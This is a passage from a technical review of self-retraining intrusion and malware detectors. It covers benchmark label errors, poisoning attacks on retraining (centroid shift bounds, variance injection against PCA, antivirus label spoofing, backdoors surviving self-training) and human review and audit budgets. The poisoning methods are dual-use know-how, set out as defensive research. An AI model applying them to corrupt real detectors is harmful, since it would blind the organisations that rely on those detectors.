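A detector that trains on the first day of CICIDS2017 and retrains every night can complete only three rounds of retraining on its own labels before the last day. In the illustrative model of error growth, a false positive rate that starts at 0.1% would by then be 0.34% with a spread factor of 0.9 and 0.54% with a factor of 1.2. Ordinary variation between days could hide that difference. After ten rounds, the detector with the factor of 1.2 would have an obviously higher rate.

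Retraining more often adds rounds without adding change to the network. In CICIDS2017, software agents imitate users, and the attacks run at scheduled times. Over five days, such a network is unlikely to gain a new backup server, office and video-conferencing system. Without unfamiliar benign traffic, a detector has few chances to make the mistakes that retraining would reinforce.

Staged attacks also make a detector's first labels unrealistically accurate. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' training data, 18.5% of the windows contain attacks. A detector with the recall and false positive rate from the earlier base-rate example would get only about one "threat" label in 180 wrong on this data, compared with 93 in 100 in that example. In the Mirai recording, 84% of packets were malicious. A detector whose own labels would corrupt it on an ordinary company network could therefore run safely on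 such data.

Kyoto 2006+ covers a long enough period for errors to accumulate, but most of its traffic comes from honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Some benign traffic comes from servers added to generate it, so the dataset is a better record of how attacks changed than of how employees' habits did. NetSight's test also used only one round of adaptation, which is too few to reveal a slow decline like the one in the malware experiments.

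### Errors in the benchmarks' own labels

Researchers need correct labels to tell whether a detector's own labels are getting worse. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked the CICIDS2017 dataset by hand and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of its traffic records.

Many of the problems came from the program that divided the traffic into flows. When two machines close a TCP connection, each sends a packet marked FIN. The program treated the connection as closed after one such packet, so the few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contained almost nothing to distinguish an attack from benign traffic, yet some were labelled "attack" and others "benign". In several attack categories, they accounted for up to half of the flows.

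The labels were based on addresses and times, so any flow between an attacker's machine and a victim's during a scheduled attack counted as malicious, whatever it contained. Many such flows carried no data from the attacker, for example because the connection had failed. One attack tool was also faulty. It was supposed to keep a web server's connections open, but it instructed the server to close them.

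These errors can lower a score or raise it. If half of the "attack" flows in a category are empty, a detector that catches every real attack but does not flag the empty flows has a measured recall of 50%. A model that uses addresses and times as inputs can score well by learning the rule behind the labels without learning to recognise attacks. Engelen and colleagues recommend leaving out these inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did so, and also removed some of the mislabelled parts of the dataset. Mousavipour and colleagues converted addresses and timestamps into numbers for their model, NetSight. It is uncertain whether this helped, because a rule learned from the 2017 addresses might give wrong results on the 2019 data.

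Engelen and colleagues obtained the highest scores reported on this traffic up to then after correcting the errors, so the errors had not simply made detectors look good. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found many more undocumented errors in CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor, affecting the staging of attacks, the calculation of features, the documentation and the labels. The researchers believe these errors undermine the results of numerous publications. They rebuilt the data and published the corrected labelling rules, which nobody had made public before.

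Such errors are a particular problem for research on self-labelling. In the example of the five-day recording, the increase to be detected was less than half a percentage point, which is too small to measure with a dataset in which a quarter of the flows are meaningless leftovers.

Real traffic avoids some problems of laboratory traffic but is harder to label. The UGR'16 dataset contains an internet provider's traffic from March to June 2016 for training, and traffic from July and August, when researchers launched attacks on the same network, for testing. Medina-Arco and colleagues report that the training portion also contained traffic from a botnet, a group of infected machines under an attacker's control, which remained unlabelled for several months. A detector trained on this portion learns to treat botnet traffic as normal. If it then misses the botnet attacks in the test portion, the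 data may be at fault, so performance figures obtained with the dataset are open to question. The same could happen at any company that trains a detector on past traffic it assumes is clean, even if no attacker contaminates that traffic deliberately.

### Which safeguards did researchers test by removing them?

Nakıp and Gelenbe came closest to testing a safeguard by removing it. They trained the same neural network on its own decisions after every 750 packets, without the trust coefficient or the rule for discarding batches. This version did significantly worse on every measure they reported, and a second type of network showed the same pattern. The comparison suggests that unrestricted learning can do harm within two hours. But the two versions also updated at different times and started differently, since the simpler one assumed that the first 750 packets were normal. We therefore can't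 tell how much the trust coefficient contributed, or whether a simple rule to stop learning during an alarm might have been enough.

Mousavipour and colleagues replaced parts of NetSight instead of removing them. When they substituted AOC-IDS's method, which chooses between encoder and decoder separately for each flow, results were worse overall, though accuracy before adaptation was slightly better. This supports their way of choosing between two labels, but it does not show how often the chosen label is wrong or whether errors would accumulate over repeated updates.

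The headline gains for ACORN-IDS and RSST-NIDS come from comparisons between complete systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of the clean reference set or the stability checks. The rationale for the clean set is strong because it brings in information from outside the detector. A direct test would leave a new kind of benign traffic out of the clean set and count the false alarms in later rounds. The stability checks assume that attacks are less steady than normal traffic, which may not hold for an intruder who copies the same amount of data every day.

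## Can an attacker exploit the retraining?

The errors described so far were accidents. But an attacker who knows that a detector retrains on what it observes can cause errors deliberately by sending it traffic or files chosen for their effect on the next model, a technique researchers call poisoning.

Accidental errors occur wherever the model is weak, and many do little harm. An attacker chooses errors that help them, repeats them as often as necessary, and adapts to any defence they know about, including the drift monitoring covered in a later section. A test on recorded traffic measures average performance, so it is a poor guide to how a detector would perform against an attacker.

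### What an attacker might want

One aim of an attacker is to make the detector accept attacks as normal, which raises the false negative rate. The intruder in the earlier example, who copied a few hundred megabytes a day, did this unintentionally.

An attacker may also try to get legitimate activity labelled as a threat, which raises the false positive rate. If the detector blocks threats automatically, it may then cut off legitimate users, such as a supplier or a group of customers. If it only raises alerts, operators may switch it off after too many false ones.

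The detector's design determines which aim is easier. If the detector keeps only a profile of normal traffic, an attacker has to stay below the threshold to influence it. If it trains a classifier on flagged events, an attacker can add false examples to the small "threat" class. In the base-rate example, that class grows by 1,080 labels a day, so an extra 100 false alarms caused by an attacker would make up about 8% of the day's new threat examples.

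### How far can an attacker move a profile of normal traffic?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how an attacker can exploit retraining in one of the simplest anomaly detectors. The detector represents each event as a point, uses the average of the training events as the centre of normal behaviour, and flags any event more than a fixed radius from that centre. Each new event it accepts enters the average and moves the centre slightly. Once the centre has moved far enough towards an attack that was just outside the boundary, the detector accepts that attack.

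Kloft and Laskov make assumptions that favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm, the training data and the current state of the model. The attacker can add events but can't change or delete existing ones. Kloft and Laskov argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and that anyone who can observe the same traffic can reconstruct roughly the same model.

If the attacker supplies all the new data, the outcome depends on whether the detector forgets old events. Let n be the number of events in the initial training data, i the number of events the attacker adds, and D the distance the centre moves, measured in radii. Then

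$$D \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right) \;\text{(nothing forgotten)}, \qquad D = \frac{i}{n} \;\text{(window of fixed size)}$$

The second formula applies to a detector that removes an average event each time it adds a new one. With 1,000 initial events, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 added events if the detector keeps every event, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed number. A detector that keeps every event is therefore much safer, but it adapts very slowly to legitimate changes.

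An attacker rarely controls all the traffic. If a share ν of the new events comes from the attacker and the window has a fixed size n, the expected shift after i new events from all sources is

$$E(D_i) = (1-c_i)\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}, \qquad c_i = \left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}$$

As i grows, c_i shrinks towards zero, so the expected shift approaches ν/(1−ν) but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05 radii if the attacker supplies 5% of the data, 0.25 radii at 20%, and one full radius at 50%. The shift is limited because legitimate events pull the centre back more strongly the further it has moved.

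This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate events. In reality, some of them fall outside the boundary as the centre moves, so they leave the training data and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The limit on the expected shift becomes

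$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 10% of the data and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 in the simpler calculation.

Both results also depend on the assumption that the average of legitimate traffic stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a detector meant to follow a changing network. If normal traffic drifts towards the attack, the attacker needs to contribute less.

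Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They then simulated one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. It succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the data and failed at 14%, which is consistent with the prediction.

### What the limit means for update rates and caps

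Slower updating delays the shift but does not reduce its final size. Suppose the attacker controls 10% of the flows on a network with 1,000,000 flows a day. If the detector's window holds one day of traffic, the centre moves half its maximum distance in about 18 hours. If the window holds 30 days, this takes about 23 days. The longer window gives people more time to notice, but the detector also adapts more slowly to the new backup server. The final distance depends on the attacker's share of the training data, so limiting that share is the more important protection.

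Kloft and Laskov point out that generating 5% or more of the traffic could take a lot of resources on a busy site. It would take far fewer on a server that receives only a few hundred requests a day. If a detector keeps a separate profile for each server, a limit on the share of training data from any one source would have to apply to each profile. Even then, an attacker with many machines could appear to be many sources.

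The cap on false positives is harder to apply without a reviewer, because a self-labelling detector can count its flags but not how many of them are wrong. In their experiment, Kloft and Laskov measured the false positive rate on 500 requests that they knew to be harmless. They recommend waiting to train on new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough of it to estimate the rate with confidence. A company could follow this advice if it maintained a set of verified benign traffic, like the clean flows that ACORN-IDS needs. The total number of flags is a cruder substitute, since it also rises during a real attack.

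The proof covers only this type of detector, and only attackers who try to get an attack accepted as normal. It provides no limit for neural networks or for attackers who want legitimate traffic blocked.

### Can robust estimation help?

A more complex detector was easy to influence in a test on data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector uses principal component analysis to learn how traffic on the network's links normally rises and falls together, and flags departures from these patterns. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured how often the detector missed a flood of traffic after an attacker had influenced the previous week's training data.

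Without interference, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Extra traffic averaging 4% on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and 10% raised it to 24%. Adding traffic gradually was even more effective, giving the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection when the volume grew by only 5% a week for three weeks. Having the detector learn more patterns did not help.

Principal component analysis is vulnerable because it finds the directions in which the data vary most, and variance is based on squared deviations. A few extreme measurements can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones. Robust estimation replaces measures like variance with ones that extreme values hardly affect. For example, the readings 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean and a median of 10. If the last reading becomes 100, the mean rises to 27.8 but the median stays at 10.

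In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to the same kind of detector. They replaced the standard method of finding patterns with a robust one, which made the detector much more resistant to poisoning. When poisoned, it also had a lower false positive rate than the original. The robust method needs careful tuning, however, because its results are sensitive to the detection threshold and the choice of patterns.

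Robust estimation works best when the false data are a minority and look extreme. A slow increase may not look extreme in any single week, and the median offers no protection once more than half of the readings are false. The method also cannot distinguish poisoned data from a harmless change, so it would discount the first few nights of the new backup for the same reason it discounts an attacker's traffic.

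### When other detectors supply the labels

An attacker can also influence a detector through labels from outside sources. Many malware detectors learn from the verdicts of antivirus products, which services such as VirusTotal collect from dozens of vendors. If enough products flag a file, researchers and companies label it as malware.

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) examines what happens if someone manipulates those verdicts. It assumes that developers treat the combined verdict as ground truth and train on it without checking. It does not assume that antivirus vendors retrain their own products on these files. The researchers altered harmless Android apps so that antivirus products detected a trace of known malware in them, although the apps remained harmless. They call this label spoofing.

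The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Antivirus products flagged all of them, with an average of 13 out of 62 products flagging each app. As a control, the researchers repackaged and uploaded 20,284 apps without the trace, and no product flagged any of them. To avoid contaminating public data, they simulated the rest of the experiment and asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 files.

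Lan and colleagues conclude that mislabelling 1% of the training data can disable a detector, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows the share of malware that five detectors caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%, after training on about 33,000 apps. The first three detectors use the same description of each app, and the two random forests use different descriptions.

| Detector | No spoofed labels | 1% spoofed | 10% spoofed |
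|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid) | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| Random forest (MalScan) | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With 1% of the labels spoofed, only the neural network lost more than four percentage points, and the size of its loss is uncertain because its results varied so much between runs. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detection rate fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. The neural network could fairly be called "disabled" with 10% of the labels spoofed, but none of the five detectors could with 1% spoofed.

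The researchers' other main finding is that five mislabelled variants of one chosen benign app, or 0.015% of the training data, could make a detector classify the unaltered app as malware. At a false positive rate of 1%, this worked in every run for four of the five detectors and in 80% of runs for the neural network. At 0.1%, it never worked on the linear model, even with 1,000 variants, and the boosted trees needed 100 variants before it worked in 80% of runs. The random forests were more vulnerable: five variants were enough in 80% and 90% of runs. Malware detection changed little, so an ordinary performance test would probably not reveal the problem. The researchers tested only one app, TikTok, and created the variants as lists of features, not as working programs.

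A detector inherits such errors because it learns to predict the antivirus verdict, which usually but not always matches what the file does. If the verdicts are wrong for 3% of files, a model that reproduces them perfectly is also wrong for 3%. Its measured accuracy is still 100% if the test labels come from the same source. Combining many products helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Thirteen products that react to the same trace count as one piece of evidence, and vendors may also copy one another's verdicts even when no attacker is involved. A network detector that takes its labels from signature alerts or a shared list of hostile addresses depends on its sources in the same way, although Lan and colleagues did not test this.

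They did test a defence that removes training examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. It failed to protect the chosen app because the mislabelled variants were close to one another, so their labels agreed. With 100 variants and a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs for the linear model, the boosted trees and both random forests. The defence also removed useful data. Even without an attack, it reduced the MalScan random forest's detection rate from 66.8% to at most 18.5%. Such a filter would also fail on the repeated backup, because by the end of the week each mislabelled flow has several similar neighbours with the same wrong label.

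Other protections might work better, such as a list of trusted developer signatures. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so the list could protect some legitimate apps. Lan and colleagues also suggest looking for nearly identical files with conflicting labels, and having detectors examine parts of an app that they currently ignore. Human review is not automatically safe either. Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which McFadden and others reduced the overall performance of an Android malware detector by introducing wrong labels into active learning.

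### Can self-training tolerate poisoned data?

Self-training can remove the effects of poisoning under some conditions. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines backdoors in image classifiers. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them all the same label. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but assigns the attacker's label to almost any image with the mark.

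The researchers used CIFAR-10, treating 20% of the images as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. The attacker had marked 10% of the labelled images. A model trained on the labelled images alone had an accuracy of 81.45% on ordinary images, and the backdoor always worked. The researchers then retrained the model on pseudo-labels only, leaving out the original labels because some of them were false.

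| Images that received pseudo-labels | Marks in the unlabelled images | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only | None | 80.06% | 0.81% |
| Unlabelled only | 10% | 72.22% | 100% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | None | 81.25% | 99.98% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 10% | 76.45% | 99.98% |

Self-training removed the backdoor only when the retraining data contained no marked images, because the new model then could not learn to link the mark to the attacker's label. If marked images remained, the old model gave them that label, and the new model learned the backdoor from them.

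Pal and colleagues weakened the backdoor, even when marked images remained, by cropping and flipping the originally labelled images before the old model assigned their pseudo-labels. This often damaged the mark enough that the model no longer responded to it. In tests with different marks and amounts of poisoning, the backdoor's success rate fell to between 2.4% and 75%, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about 8 to 11 percentage points compared with the original model. A variant that first learned to group similar images without labels reduced the success rate to 0.92%, but they tested it against only one kind of backdoor.

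These conditions would be difficult to meet in intrusion detection. The unlabelled data come from the monitored network, where the attacker can send traffic, so defenders can't assume the data are clean. Network flows have no obvious equivalent of cropping a picture, and a change large enough to remove a hidden pattern might also remove the evidence of an attack. The method also depends on discarding the original labels. When Alam and colleagues did that in their long Android test, where the original labels had not been poisoned, the malware detector ended up worse than one that had never retrained.

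## How much human review is needed, and of which cases?

Analysts usually see only the alerts, so they don't find out whether the events the detector let through were benign. This is called one-sided feedback. In the base-rate example, an analyst who checked all 1,080 flagged flows could correct the 1,000 false alarms before the detector retrained, but the 20 missed attack flows would stay in the training data as benign because nobody looked at them. Similarly, a bank finds out whether a customer will repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

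Reviewing alerts therefore measures precision but not recall. Suppose that after a month of corrections the detector flags 300 benign flows a day and catches 60 attack flows. Precision has risen from 7.4% to 16.7% and the queue is a third of its former length, so the detector appears to have improved. But recall has fallen from 80% to 60%, which analysts cannot tell from the queue.

Correcting false alarms may even contribute to the decline. Each correction gives the detector a benign example that resembles an attack, which makes it flag less. Correctly labelled missed attacks would counteract this, but when only alerts are reviewed, missed attacks stay in the training data labelled as benign and also make the detector flag less.

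Some missed attacks are discovered through a customer's complaint, a ransom note or other outside evidence. These discoveries tend to come late and are more likely when an attack does visible damage. A detector can leave unflagged events unlabelled instead of marking them benign, which avoids some wrong labels but finds no attacks. To find the attacks it missed, someone has to review events that caused no alert.

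### Which cases should reviewers see?

People can't review a million flows a day, so it matters which ones they review. Each common selection method has its own blind spot.

| Cases chosen | What reviewers tend to find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most anomalous | New kinds of event, including new attacks | Attacks that resemble normal traffic |
| Most uncertain | Borderline cases between known attacks and known benign traffic | Attacks that the model confidently calls benign |
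| Typical of a cluster | Good examples of each large group | Small groups hidden inside large ones |
| Random | An unbiased picture of all traffic | Almost any rare attack, unless the sample is very large |

For a detector that flags anomalies, reviewing the most anomalous events mostly means reviewing the alerts again, so it does little about one-sided feedback.

Uncertainty sampling has a blind spot, which Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach call sampling bias and take as their starting point in *ILAB* (2017). In their example, two benign families make up 45% and 40% of the data, and three malicious families make up 10%, 4% and 1%. The smallest malicious family lies on the benign side of the model's first boundary. Uncertainty sampling selects only events near the boundary for labelling, so the labels gradually refine the boundary between the 40% benign family and the 4% malicious one. The model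 classifies the 1% family as benign with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling never selects it for labelling and the model never learns to detect it.

They think this risk is greater in intrusion detection than elsewhere. A random sample contains too few attacks to start from, so the first examples often come from signatures, which probably cover only a few attack families.

Their method, ILAB, asks reviewers to name the family of each event as well as to label it malicious or benign. In their experiments, each round covered 100 events:

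1. A simple classifier trains on the events labelled so far and predicts a label for all the others.
2. The reviewer gets the ten events closest to the boundary.
3. ILAB separates the remaining events into predicted malicious and predicted benign, and assigns each to one of the families that the reviewer has named.
4. It fills the other 90 places from these families. Half are events that fit their family badly and might belong to a new one, and half are typical members.
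5. The reviewer labels all 100, and the next round starts.

ILAB also searches the events it predicts are benign, because a whole malicious family may be among them. This is its main protection against one-sided feedback. It selects typical members of each family for labeling because a training set of only borderline cases and outliers represents the families poorly. In one test, two methods that selected only unusual or uncertain cases got worse during the first rounds, even though every label was correct.

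Beaugnon and colleagues tested ILAB on 10,000 PDF files and 74,826 network connections, 10% of them malicious, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. On both datasets, uncertainty sampling missed many families, while ILAB found almost all of them and produced the best detector. An earlier method, Aladin, found slightly more families but detected attacks less well, and its waiting times between rounds grew sharply. The test probably favours methods that look for families, because the researchers used automatic clustering to create all the PDF families and the benign network families, and families on a real network might be less tidy.

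They then used ILAB on real traffic from one working day in 2016, which contained 120 million flows that they summarised as 463,913 external addresses. They started with 70 obvious scans and 70 normal addresses, and an expert labelled 1,000 more, never waiting more than 40 seconds between rounds. The expert found slower and stealthier scans, floods of connection requests meant to exhaust the network's resources, and harmless anomalies such as misconfigured machines. The project shows that a reviewer can find new kinds of event with 1,000 labels, but not how much detection improves, because the paper does not report how well the resulting detector worked the next day.

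### Can a detector learn which cases to ask about?

The best mix of cases may change as labels accumulate. *Jasmine* (Klein, Bhulai and colleagues, 2021) describes a network detector that adjusts the mix automatically. Each round, it sends the reviewer 40 flows, some anomalous, some uncertain and some random. Half of the anomalous and uncertain flows come from traffic the model classifies as benign.

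After each round, Jasmine calculates how wrong the model was about the anomalous flows, and does the same for the uncertain ones. In the simplest version, with ŷ as the predicted probability of an attack, y as the reviewer's answer (1 for an attack, 0 for benign) and n as the number of flows of that type, the measure is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{misclassified}} |\hat{y}-y|$$

The type with the higher δ gets more places in the next round. Suppose the reviewer labels 16 flows of each type. The model is wrong about four anomalous flows, by 0.9 each, so their δ is 0.225. It is wrong about eight uncertain flows, by 0.55 each, so their δ is 0.275, and the next round contains more uncertain flows. The measure is probably biased toward uncertain flows, because a model tends to be wrong on about half of the cases it is least certain of. Uncertain flows can therefore score higher even if correcting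 the four confident mistakes would have improved the model more. Klein and colleagues also suspect this bias, because Jasmine did not choose more anomalous flows in a test where those worked best at first.

That test used NSL-KDD, an old but popular collection of network connections whose test data contain attacks missing from the training data. The researchers also ran it with the training and test data shuffled together, which removes most of the novelty, and on a newer collection, UNSW-NB15. The table compares Jasmine with simpler rules after about 1,000 labels and after about 15,000, starting from 125. All the methods used the same type of classifier, and the researchers measured performance by the F1 score over all rounds up to that point.

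| Jasmine compared with | NSL-KDD | NSL-KDD, shuffled | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half anomalous, half uncertain | Worse, then better | No clear difference | Worse, then no clear difference |
| Uncertain only | Better, then worse | No clear difference | Worse, then no clear difference |
| Anomalous only | Worse, then better | Better throughout | Better throughout |
| Random only | Better throughout | Better throughout | Better throughout |

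The results only partly support the paper's claim that Jasmine is more robust than fixed rules. Jasmine never did worse than random selection, and it recovered from its poor starts against the fixed mix. But asking about only the most uncertain flows worked as well or better in most comparisons. Anomalous flows were most useful early on and in the one test with new attacks, the situation that matters most to a company. They became less useful as the training set filled with unusual flows.

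Results on NSL-KDD also show that a shuffled test can greatly overstate a detector's performance. With every training label available, the classifier's F1 score was about 99 on the shuffled data but only 76 on the original test set, where flagging everything would have scored 72.5.

Jasmine's random flows cannot serve as a lasting check on missed attacks, because their share shrinks by design. At one setting the researchers tried, the share halves with every 400 labels. After 2,000 labels, it would be a thirty-second of its starting value, which is less than one flow per round.

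### What do 50 or 400 labels a month buy?

The best figures on limited human labelling come from malware research. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) combines monthly human labels with self-training on Android apps. It starts with true labels for 40% of its training data. For each unlabelled app, it makes two altered copies by flipping about 1% of the app's yes-or-no features in one and 5% in the other. If the model is at least 95% confident about the lightly altered copy, its prediction becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains to give the heavily altered copy the same label. Each month the researchers test the model on new apps, then give it the true labels for a fixed number of them and retrain it.

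The table gives F1 scores on three collections. The last one, LAMDA, runs from 2013 to January 2025 and has the strongest drift.

| Human labels per month | APIGraph | Apps from 2019–2021 | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained once | 67.2 | 59.4 | 30.9 |
| 50 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| 100 | 91.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| 200 | 92.6 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 400 | 93.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 |

Most of the gain is associated with the first 50 labels. On APIGraph, the score rises by 22.9 points with the first 50 and by another 3.4 with the next 350. But the model in the top row never retrains, so the gain at 50 labels also includes any effect of monthly retraining on pseudo-labels. To isolate the effect of human labels, the comparison would need a model that retrains every month on its own labels alone.

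Another comparison comes closer, because it keeps the monthly retraining and the budget of 400 labels and changes only which apps the reviewers see.

| How the 400 apps are chosen | APIGraph | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.9 | 36.1 |
| Most uncertain | 92.3 | 75.7 |
| Furthest from any labelled app | 92.1 | 75.3 |
| CITADEL's combined score | 93.0 | 77.0 |

On LAMDA, the detector missed 67.2% of the malware when 400 random apps were labeled each month, but only 25.7% when the 400 were the apps it was least certain about. A company that reviewed only random cases would therefore improve its detector little by training on them. The combined score performs only slightly better than the scores it combines.

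One reason may be that the score has fewer parts than it appears to have. Haque and colleagues add up three quantities for each app, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\hat{M}) + \hat{D} + (1-\hat{C})$$

D is the distance to the nearest labelled app, C is the model's confidence in its prediction, and M is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. These probabilities add up to 1, so M is always 2C − 1. After rescaling, M and C are identical, so the score counts uncertainty twice and distance once. The researchers report a much lower result for confidence alone (85.1 on APIGraph) than for the margin alone. Since both rank the apps in the same order, the gap must come from some other difference, perhaps the 75% cut-off they applied to confidence.

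ADAPT's two Android tests covered the same periods as CITADEL's, so they allow a rough comparison with self-training alone. Without any new human labels, ADAPT with XGBoost scored 73.2 on APIGraph and 57.1 on the later apps, compared with 90.1 and 72.7 for CITADEL with 50 labels a month. The human labels can't explain the whole difference, because even with true labels for every new app, XGBoost scored only 85.5 and 68.3 in the ADAPT experiments, still below CITADEL's scores. The models also differ, and the ADAPT researchers had removed duplicate apps, which makes a test harder. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues report that MORPH also reduces labelling effort when combined with active learning, which fits the pattern of using pseudo-labels for familiar cases and people for new ones.

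More labels do not always help. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, started with true labels for 20% of the files from the first months and then chose a fixed number of new files for review each month. They selected files unlike anything the model had learned, balanced between benign and malicious. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, averaged over the months. For new malware, it was:

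| Labels per month | BODMAS (Windows) | Apps from 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 150 | 0.782 | 0.855 |
| 200 | 0.777 | – |

The differences on BODMAS are smaller than the variation between runs, so there is no sign that 200 labels a month were better than 50. The starting labels mattered more for HCL, an earlier active-learning method. With 100 new labels a month, it scored 0.795 on BODMAS when all the early files had labels and 0.613 when only 20% did, so the modest monthly review did not make up for the missing labels. SEED did about as well with 20% of the early labels as HCL did with all of them, so a suitable training method can reduce this dependence. All the detectors in these comparisons received human labels, so the results can't show how SEED would do on pseudo-labels alone.

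Human review does not guarantee a usable detector. In the CITADEL experiments, another method given 400 labels a month missed 2.5% of the malware in the LAMDA dataset but flagged 89.8% of the benign apps as malware.

Whether a company can produce 400 labels a month depends on whether the estimate of 80 samples a day by Miller and others applies to a whole company or to one analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues took it as a company's capacity, but both CITADEL and SEED cite it as a single analyst's, in which case one analyst could label 400 samples in a five-day week.

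The budgets also don't transfer directly to networks. APIGraph contains about 3,800 apps a month, so 400 labels cover roughly one in ten. On the network in the base-rate example, 400 labels a month would cover one flow in 75,000. A small number of well-chosen labels may still provide most of the benefit. Grouping flows also helps. Beaugnon and colleagues reduced the number of items to label by a factor of about 260 by labelling addresses instead of flows, although judging a day's traffic from one address takes longer than judging a single flow.

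### What does it cost to check unflagged events?

Uncertain and unusual cases are useful for training, but they can't show what share of attacks the detector misses overall, because they come from the parts of the data where the model performs badly or has low confidence. Estimating that rate requires an audit sample drawn at random from the unflagged events.

Suppose reviewers check n random unflagged events and find no attack. If the true share of attacks among unflagged events is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

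$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean events, the bound is about 1%, so almost 10,000 of the 998,920 unflagged flows could still be attacks. The table applies the bound to the base-rate example, where the detector catches 80 attack flows a day. The last column assumes that reviewers take half a minute per case, as the e-mail analysts did.

| Clean events in sample | Upper bound on missed share | Missed flows a day could be as high as | Recall could be as low as | Review time |
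|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | 0.8% | 2.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% | 27 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 44% | 265 hours |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 20 | 80% | 1,325 hours |

Even if reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 300 events, the detector could still be missing more than 99% of attack flows. A sample of 30,000 would take an analyst 375 working days at 80 cases a day, and even if it contained no attacks, the detector could still be missing more attacks than it detects. The detector in the example misses only 20 attack flows, so a sample of 30,000 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them. If reviewers found one attack among 300 events, the upper bound on the share of attacks in the traffic being sampled would rise to about 1.6%.

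Small audits can still catch large failures. If a configuration error made the detector ignore a busy part of the network where 2% of the flows were hostile, a random sample of 300 flows from that part would almost certainly include at least one hostile flow. Reviewers can also spread a large sample over time. Reviewing a thousand events a day for a month gives the 0.01% bound, but only for the month's average, and a detector that retrains every night may be very different by the end of the month.

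Stratified sampling lowers the cost by dividing the unflagged events into groups, or strata, and sampling the riskier ones more heavily. With N_h events in stratum h, of which reviewers check n_h and find x_h attacks, the estimated total of missed attacks is

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h$$

Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged flows scored just below the threshold, and that they contain 15 of the 20 missed attack flows. The other 988,920 flows contain five. The most efficient sampling plan takes about 15% of the sample from the smaller group, though it holds only 1% of the flows. This plan estimates the number of missed attack flows as precisely as a simple random sample about three times as large. If the smaller group contained 19 of the 20, the simple random sample would need to be almost ten times as large.

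The estimate is unbiased even if the company has guessed wrongly about where the attacks are, as long as it samples at random from every stratum. But a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 3,000 divided in this way, each attack found in the large group counts as 387 missed attacks, so one chance discovery can change the estimate greatly. A clean sample from the small group provides no evidence about the large one. To show that no more than 0.01% of the 988,920 flows in the large group are attacks, reviewers have to check about 30,000 of them, unless they assume that attacks are rarer there.

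That assumption is risky for a self-labelling detector if the strata depend on the detector's own scores. Retraining gradually lowers the scores of the intruder's daily transfers, so after enough rounds they would move from the closely checked stratum to the one that reviewers rarely check. Strata based on outside knowledge, such as traffic from file servers or from accounts with administrator rights, avoid this.

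### How good are the reviewers?

The simulations and budget tables above used the datasets' own labels in place of a human reviewer, so their scores assume a reviewer who is as accurate as the benchmark and never gets tired. The e-mail analysts gave themselves modest ratings and often disagreed, which suggests that real reviewers are less reliable. Self-ratings don't measure error rates, but the rate of disagreement sets a minimum for the average error rate. If two reviewers label 20% of the cases differently, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It may be higher, because they can also agree on a wrong label.

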